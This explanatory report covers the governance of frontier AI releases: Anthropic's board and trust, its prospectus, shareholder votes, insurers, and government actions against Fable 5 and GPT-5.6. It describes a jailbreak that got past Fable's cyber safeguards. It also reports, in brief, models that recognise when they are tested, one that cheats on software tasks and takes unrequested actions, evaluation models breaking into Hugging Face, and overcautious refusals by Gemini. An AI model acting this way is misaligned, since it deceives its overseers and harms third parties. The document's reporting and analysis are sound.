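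A vacancy can leave the trust without a board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that in early October 2026, before the IPO, the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board. If the trust's three directors had voted for a delay and the other three against, Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie. At that time, Anthropic had not published the trust's own rules or a voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust appoints.

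Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share expires once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public investors hold Class A shares, which have the other 49.9 per cent of the votes however many of them Anthropic issues.

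thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of share, with votes on a few special matters. On this reading, a trust that tried to impose an unpopular delay could be overruled unless either the founders or enough of the staff supported it. thezvi also thought the trustees looked more like guardians of good governance than specialists in AI safety. The four in office in October included a global health executive, a former central banker and an astrophysicist.

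| Who | Power over a release | How others can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety and security committee | Can halt it directly | The nonprofit's board can replace the members |
| Microsoft–OpenAI joint board | Had to approve the most capable models | The companies may already have dropped it |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors, who can halt it | Founders and employees can act together |
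| Anthropic's founders | Elect the other directors, and two sit on the board | The trust's directors can outvote them |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | None, except a say over some directors if the founders are split | The founders can outvote them |

Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic, but their Class N shares generally have no vote. They can therefore put pressure on a release only through their contracts to supply computing power.

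### What directors may weigh against profit

Anthropic's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law doesn't rank the three. Courts accept the directors' balance if the directors were well informed and had no personal stake, unless nobody of sound judgement would have approved the decision.

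Directors of an ordinary company can also pause for testing if they believe the pause will protect the company's long-run value. Public benefit status matters when a delay would lose shareholders money even in the long run. In the invented example, the developer that bore little of the harm lost money by testing, because most of the benefit went to other people. A public benefit corporation's board could defend such a test to its shareholders, which an ordinary board would struggle to do.

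A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* argued that Anthropic's board could dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if it openly expected a massive loss of shareholder value, provided it had weighed shareholders' interests by a reasonable process. The same reasoning would apply to a long delay.

Delaware law would also protect directors who released a model quickly. A board that studied the same test results and decided that patients and businesses needed the model now would have balanced the interests too. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over that balance, and at a listed company they need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The law therefore allows directors to pause but puts almost no pressure on them to do so.

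### The prospectus as a case for speed

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. In a draft, the company told investors that new models drive its usage and revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni of Reuters. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A two-month delay for testing could therefore take up much of the period when a model sells best, unless its successor is also late.

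Anthropic warned that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them. It disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*).

Anthropic's computing contracts add to the pressure to deploy quickly. The company had signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $17 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* noted a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments not included in that total.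 Under its agreements with SpaceXAI, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

Most of these bills are fixed, but pausing training can save some money. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. A company that short of chips can use some of the ones freed by a training pause to serve customers, and rent fewer at the higher price. Postponing the release of a finished model doesn't save this money, because the company has already paid to train it.

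### The same prospectus as a case for testing

Anthropic admitted that a model's abilities may emerge only after release, and that it might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Investors who take this seriously should want the company to find such abilities before release. But Anthropic also acknowledged that models may recognise when they are being tested, so investors cannot be sure that delaying release for testing would protect them much.

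Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. Its models now contribute to its research, and it warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In the November amendment, it added that it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Investors learned from this that extra safety requirements might soon apply to the research the company's growth depends on.

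Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. More testing at Anthropic would not protect its shareholders from a backlash caused by an accident at OpenAI. They therefore have a reason to support a rule that binds every developer, as does an investor with stakes in several rivals.

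The filing does little to help investors weigh these reasons against each other, because they can put a figure on the SpaceXAI bill but not on the benefit of another month of tests. Wang and Soni found that Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain, but did not disclose what it spends. Anthropic said separately that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research computing in a sample week in July.

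These warnings also have a legal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic telling buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. Anyone who bought shares after that warning would find it hard to complain that a delay came as a surprise. US securities law also lets investors sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic's claim there to have delayed pretraining is better evidence than the same claim in a blog post. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, accepted for this reason that the company had moved something, but pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date.

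### Shareholder votes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Shareholders of a listed company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. In the United States most of these proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore them even if they pass. The number of AI-related proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time in 2026, but their average support was only 7.6 per cent, down from 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 21.4 per cent in 2024, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

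The proposal most relevant to testing came from the Canadian investor group SHARE, the fund manager Parnassus and the Danish pension fund PFA. They asked Alphabet to make its board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, including risks to users' human rights. SHARE (2026) argued that no Alphabet board committee was clearly responsible for those risks, while Meta and Microsoft had already assigned AI oversight to a committee. The proposal received 3.7 per cent of the vote.

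Dual-class shares explain part of this result. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with ten votes each, which give them 52.9 per cent of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8 per cent at Meta, with less than a fifth of the economic value. No proposal can pass if they oppose it. The table shows estimated support among the other shareholders, assuming that the founders voted against each proposal and that every shareholder voted.

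| Proposal in 2026 | Support, all votes | Estimated support without the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: one vote for every share | 26.5% | 68% |
| Alphabet: one vote for every share | 31.2% | 66% |
| Meta: report on risks from AI training data | 10.2% | 26% |
| Alphabet: report on risks from AI training data | 12.3% | 26% |
| Alphabet: audit committee to oversee AI | 3.7% | 8% |
| Amazon: report on AI, data centres and climate targets | 18.4% | Not applicable |
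| Amazon: AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% | Not applicable |

The votes of Alphabet's founders defeated the proposals for equal voting rights, which most other shareholders supported. The AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. Amazon has no special class of founders' shares, and its shareholders rejected AI proposals just as firmly. Glass Lewis thinks that investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy, and that some may have worried about overloading Alphabet's audit committee.

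Larger investors sometimes join in. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, backed a proposal for Alphabet to report on how governments might misuse its cloud and AI services. Nolan (2026) reported in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that the coalition behind the proposal held about $2.2 billion of shares in a company worth $4.4 trillion and did not expect to win. Its members hoped instead to embarrass management into a review.

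None of these proposals asked for a pause for testing. One that did might never reach a vote, because US rules let companies exclude proposals about their ordinary business, which may well include the timing of a product launch. Companies could also exclude proposals more easily in 2026, after the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped reviewing most of their requests to do so. None of the seven proposals that Amazon tried to exclude that year reached the ballot, compared with four of 12 in 2025.

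Anthropic's public shareholders will be in a similar position to Meta's. Even if all of them voted for longer testing, the founders could defeat the proposal with their single share. Investors may accept this because similar companies have done well. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that US technology companies with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing.

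### What insurers can ask for

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting what they cover. In January 2026, new standard wordings became available for US general liability policies, which pay for injuries and damage that a business causes to others. One optional exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. A narrower version, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI.

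An insurance exclusion for AI errors leaves the business to pay for the harm itself. That gives it a reason to be careful if it has enough money to lose, but doesn't require anyone to test. An exclusion can also lead customers to put pressure on developers. Before buying, a hospital whose insurer won't cover AI errors may ask the developer for test results or a promise to pay if something goes wrong.

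Insurers can press for testing directly by making it a condition of cover. Armilla, a company that arranges AI cover through the Lloyd's of London market, assesses a model before insuring it and pays if its performance later falls below an agreed level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links cover to certification under its own standard, which requires outside tests of AI agents. A business that wants this cover has to wait until the tests are finished.

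An insurer can also hold a customer to what it says about its precautions. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics maker's cyber policy because the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, an extra check on users' identities. The company agreed to the cancellation. An AI developer could lose its cover in the same way if it claimed in its application to test every model before release, then skipped the tests to meet a launch date.

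Policies like these suit a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund, but they are too small to make a developer delay a frontier model. In the invented example, the month of testing lowers the chance of a payout by one percentage point and costs the developer $300 million. If an insurer had sold the developer $1 billion of cover, the testing would save the insurer $10 million on average, so it could offer a discount of no more than that. The cover would have to reach $30 billion before the discount could match the cost of the delay. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could insure a catastrophic incident, CBS News reported.

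Unless a law requires developers to buy insurance, insurers are likely to affect the businesses that use AI before they affect the companies that train it.

### Safety frameworks as promises

The public has given developers nothing in return for their safety frameworks, so it generally cannot enforce them as contracts when developers change them. Anthropic has changed its framework repeatedly. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards in May 2025 without having fully defined ASL-4. The company replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced that promise, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Anthropic had not published the detailed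 warning signs that the 2023 version also promised.

The change in February 2026 went further. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a given capability unless it could be certain the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

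Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the industry from what Anthropic will do itself, and adds a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic still says it would delay development if it believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its own leaders judge whether both conditions are met, and a company roughly level with OpenAI can reasonably say that it does not lead.

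Supporters of the change can point out that earlier versions of the policy always allowed revisions and warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had not described the policy that way in private conversations. At most, they had said the company would revise it as it learned what worked. If so, people who joined or praised Anthropic because of the promise were relying on a stronger commitment than the written policy contained.

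A rigid promise may force a company to choose between breaking it and stopping over a risk it no longer thinks serious. But a promise that a company can drop under competitive pressure is weakest when a pause would hurt the company most, which is when outsiders most need the promise. Revision has also become routine. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anyone relying on a framework has to check which version applied on the release date.

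### What evaluators may see and publish

Developers' contracts with outside evaluators determine whether anyone independent can check their promises. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

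OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets out the terms of its agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks might be reasonable while engineers fix a security flaw, but it could also mean that customers read about a fault only after the model is on sale.

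The announced terms do not give any evaluator the power to stop a release. Evaluators' influence depends on what the developer expects them to publish, and therefore on how much they can access. Tech Trenches complained that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when a training run was due to start, or whether the company observes its 14-day waiting period. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt from the wait. An evaluator could check all of this with access to training schedules and internal usage records, but not with access to the finished model alone.

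## Case histories: governments that stopped or slowed a release

European authorities delayed three well-known chatbots between 2023 and 2025 over the use of personal data. In June 2026, US officials stopped one developer's models and slowed another's because they feared cyberattacks. Only the US cases involved tests of what the models could do.

### Privacy delays in Europe

In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details to other users. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU privacy regulator for Google and Meta because their EU headquarters are in Dublin. Both companies held back their chatbots while it asked questions, although it had not ordered them to.

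| Product | What worried the authority | What the company changed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | The leak, the legal basis for training on personal data, false statements about people, and the lack of an age check | Fuller privacy notices, a form for objecting to training, an age check, and deletion of false statements on request | 31 March to 28 April 2023 |
| Google's Bard in the EU | Google had not supplied its privacy assessment | Clearer notices, more user controls, and a promise to report back after three months | Mid-June to 13 July 2023 |
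| Meta AI in the EU | A plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts | It launched an assistant that had not learned from EU users' data, and later made it easier to object to such training | June 2024 to March 2025 |

The authorities could settle most of their concerns by reading documents and checking what the companies told users, and none of these delays depended on a test of the chatbot's capabilities. The Garante did complain about one aspect of the model's behaviour, its false statements about people. OpenAI said it had no technical means of correcting these statements, so it offered to delete them.

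Meta's delay was partly its own choice. The Irish authority had asked it only to postpone training on Europeans' posts. Meta held back the whole assistant, saying it would be second-rate without those posts, and then launched it without them nine months later.

If the authorities had not intervened, ChatGPT would have stayed online in Italy, Bard would have reached the EU about a month earlier, and Meta AI would probably have arrived in 2024. OpenAI might have added some of the privacy controls anyway, since that April it gave users everywhere a way to keep their chats out of training. But it probably would not have added an age check within a month.

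### Fable 5 before the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. It sold Fable 5 to the public but offered Mythos 5 only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and repair software flaws.

Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyberattacks in the month before the launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It set Fable's misuse classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. When a classifier blocked a request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead.

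Anthropic's relations with the US government were already poor. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Officials had also approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the first Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China.

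The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited in Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). But a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

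### Amazon's warning

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied much of its computing power and offered its models to cloud customers. After Fable launched, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak (a way to make a model do something its safeguards should block), which Amazon reported to Anthropic first.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

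It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon would not discuss its conversations with officials. At least five other companies called officials to raise concerns that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

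Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown, both as an investor and because its own customers would lose access to Fable. Commercial sabotage is therefore an unlikely motive, although Amazon also sells models that compete with Anthropic's. Jassy may not have expected the government to go so far. His influence came from having a test result and being able to speak directly to the Treasury Secretary, not from Amazon's shares or contracts.

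### The order of 12 June

An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. But a source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that day giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

The Commerce Department's export-control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not block only foreigners, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including its own foreign staff. Lawyers dispute the letter's legal basis.

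David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's account the next day. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's full cyber capabilities. Sacks said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration "reluctantly" issued the order after Amodei refused.

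Sacks thought any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious, and he said Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak affected only one kind of behaviour, left the other safeguards working, and produced nothing that users couldn't get from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company said such a flaw should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a fair and transparent process (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

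Anthropic's objection to a recall fits Sacks's claim that it refused to withdraw the model, but whether the company also refused to fix the flaw is less clear. If Anthropic's account of the deadline is right, it had ninety minutes, which is too short to train and test a new classifier, so it could have complied in time only by withdrawing the model.

Semafor's sources said the government also issued the order because it suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan noted that Semafor could not learn what evidence there was for this, and that Anthropic said officials had not raised it with the company.

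In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing body. If CAISI first learned of the jailbreak from Jassy's warning, it had about a day to assess the jailbreak before the letter went out.

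### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic later gave weaker models the tasks from Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software flaws as Fable. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small model Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion, because Fable had only done the kind of work defenders need from it.

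These findings suggest that the reported jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, but they don't show how much further a skilled attacker could have gone by building on it. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what Amazon had obtained with it, while officials considered what an attacker might obtain if more of the safeguards failed.

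The comparison with weaker models can also support wider restrictions, because if those models can do the same work, they may need stronger safeguards too. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, said he had used a less powerful Claude model to carry out a complete ransomware attack in a demonstration. While Jassy worried about all frontier models, Jenkins argued that the government should strengthen computer security instead of policing models.

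The order left the weaker models on sale, so anyone who wanted only what Amazon's researchers had obtained could still get it from those models throughout the shutdown. In Commey's analysis of withholding, delay is useful only while attackers lack a substitute, and for these tasks they already had several.

### What ended the order

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model. In a report that Willison quoted, a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that resolving the dispute might depend on an "attitude fix" at Anthropic.

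Anthropic then trained a new misuse classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Amazon's testers helped improve them, and its cloud division, AWS, endorsed the result in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*.

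Anthropic restored the models in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because officials knew who would be using it.

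The classifier was a real fix, but it probably wasn't the only reason for the government's decision. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI did not consider even the old safeguards weak. The new classifier also targeted one known technique, and Anthropic still thought that making any model immune to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

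Anthropic had also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with help from its staff. It had promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a letter from Lutnick reportedly recorded that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and tell the government about malicious activity.

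Anthropic also had a commercial reason to settle. Bove (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility from the administration could have hindered the public share sale the company was preparing.

Developers and governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The jailbreak Amazon discovered would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. That may be the right way to judge a jailbreak, but Anthropic proposed the standard after a dispute in which it had used the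 same argument as its main defence.

### What would have happened to Fable without the order

Without the order, Fable would almost certainly have stayed on sale. Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak from Amazon and would probably have repaired it, since it says it routinely updates its classifiers as it learns about new techniques. But Anthropic regarded the behaviour as borderline, and the repair made Fable more frustrating for programmers, so the company might have taken longer or chosen a milder fix. The order probably led to a stricter repair sooner and more access for government testers, though nobody has shown that it prevented an attack.

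It may also have made companies less willing to share information. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI developers might become less open with the government about their models, Nolan reported. Outside testers could also become less open. A cloud provider that finds a flaw may hesitate to tell officials if doing so might lead them to withdraw a product its customers use.

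Earlier testing might have avoided much of the disruption. If CAISI or Amazon had found the jailbreak before 9 June, the same repair could have delayed the launch by a couple of weeks. Customers were already using the model when the order arrived. The British MP Al Carns said they included hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved partners

The government intervened earlier with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

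A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. The request did not follow a reported jailbreak. Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted every relevant part of government to have tested and approved the model. By contrast, Kessler said the letter to Anthropic had gone out without review by other departments.

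OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had approved the partners.

Altman accepted the need for extensive safety testing but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*). OpenAI also complained that the restriction kept its best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems.

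This objection is reasonable, because officials who choose 20 companies for early access give those companies an advantage over their competitors, and they can't learn from testing the model which companies deserve it. But somebody has to choose the first users in any staged release. A developer choosing alone might favour its largest customers over a hospital or water company with more urgent flaws to repair. Published criteria would deal with much of the problem, whoever made the choice.

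### What the GPT-5.6 review tested

Before the limited release, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that worked in many situations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the general release on 9 July, gave the same figure, so most of this search probably took place before the partners got access.

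OpenAI had also tested whether Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, could attack the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated Sol's cyber capabilities below the Critical threshold in its safety framework. It acknowledged that such tests could not cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

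CAISI then ran its own tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Government reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" as a result and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The size of those changes is hard to judge. Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on OpenAI's earlier models. But OpenAI had already strengthened them before the limited release, so the comparison doesn't show how much the government's review added.

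On 7 July, a source said the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release. A White House official objected to this description, saying "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A week earlier, Lutnick had said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

OpenAI agreed to wait without being ordered to, but Fable was still offline at the time. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. It had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic, and it was discussing a possible government stake in the company. If that deal went through, the government would be vetting products it stood to profit from.

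Within two weeks of the order, officials asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, to restrict a comparable model. This suggests that they were genuinely worried about cyberattacks, though some suspected them of punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, a charge Sacks denied. But officials made their request to OpenAI before its launch, while Anthropic says they gave it a 90-minute deadline after its own. The jailbreak may explain some of that difference, and Anthropic's poor relationship with the administration may explain the rest.

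Without the request, OpenAI would probably have made GPT-5.6 generally available around 26 June, 13 days earlier than it did. It might still have chosen to run a short preview first, because it also gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release. Some of the changes would probably have followed later, as users and outside testers reported problems.

The review addressed the government's stated concern more directly than the order against Anthropic had. Officials were worried about a powerful model's cyber capabilities and safeguards, CAISI tested it, and OpenAI made changes before the public could use it. But the review focused mainly on what people might do with the model, rather than on what the model might do on its own. The Center for AI Safety noted that METR had caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested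 in the same setting. OpenAI also found that Sol was more likely than its predecessor to take actions that users had not requested, though such actions were still rare.

OpenAI released the model despite both findings. Twelve days later, it disclosed that models in one of its evaluations had broken into Hugging Face. Restricting which customers could use GPT-5.6 would not have prevented this attack, because it began inside OpenAI.

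## Case histories: funders, parent companies and partners

US officials had no financial stake in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Parent companies, funders and business partners have a stake in the systems they hold back, but they may have something more valuable to protect.

A developer's owner usually has other businesses that a failure would damage. The owner is a richer target for lawsuits than the developer, and its other products may depend on the goodwill of the same regulators. Grant-makers answer to donors, and government agencies answer to legislators. The researchers worry less about these pressures and mostly want to finish the system and see people use it.

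In the invented example, a month of testing cost $300 million and was worth $50 million to the developer that bore 10 per cent of the harm. An owner would order the test only if the fault would also cost its other businesses more than $25 billion. That is less than 0.6 per cent of Alphabet's 2026 value of $4.4 trillion, but few other owners have so much to lose. Owners may also want an early release if the new system would help them sell something else.

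### Google's chatbots

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project in about 2018. His team later asked to release it, even if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to a former product manager quoted in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

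Noam Shazeer then joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA. He had helped develop the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models. He and De Freitas pressed Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to build it into Google Assistant, and to offer a public demonstration. Executives allowed experiments with Assistant but no demonstration. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, whose role-playing chatbots came out in 2022.

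Current and former employees told Fox Business that executives feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Shazeer similarly told Business Insider (2023) that large companies weigh "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain". Both accounts rely partly on people who had left Google, some of them frustrated. But executives themselves told staff in December 2022 that releasing LaMDA too quickly could damage the brand, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

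Google said it had reviewed LaMDA many times, but it never said publicly what the chatbot would have to do to pass. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on the same work, the day before Microsoft presented a new version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because of the excitement about chatbots. LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, but the timing suggests that competition mattered more in the decision to release Bard. Protecting search advertising had been a reason to wait while the main danger was an embarrassing Google chatbot, but it became a reason to hurry once a rival's chatbot threatened that business.

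Google had reason to be cautious. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler, and later had to restrict the new Bing within weeks of announcing it. By waiting, Google avoided a similar embarrassment for several years, but the public still got such chatbots in 2022, when OpenAI and former Google researchers each released one.

### Gemini's images of people

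Google moved faster with Gemini, Bard's successor. In February 2024 it added an image generator that could depict people, then switched off images of people about three weeks later because some were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as some historical scenes. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

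Google was still protecting its main business from its chatbot. In his apology, Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of Google's search engine, pointed out that the Gemini app was separate from Search and recommended Search to anyone who wanted reliable information on current events.

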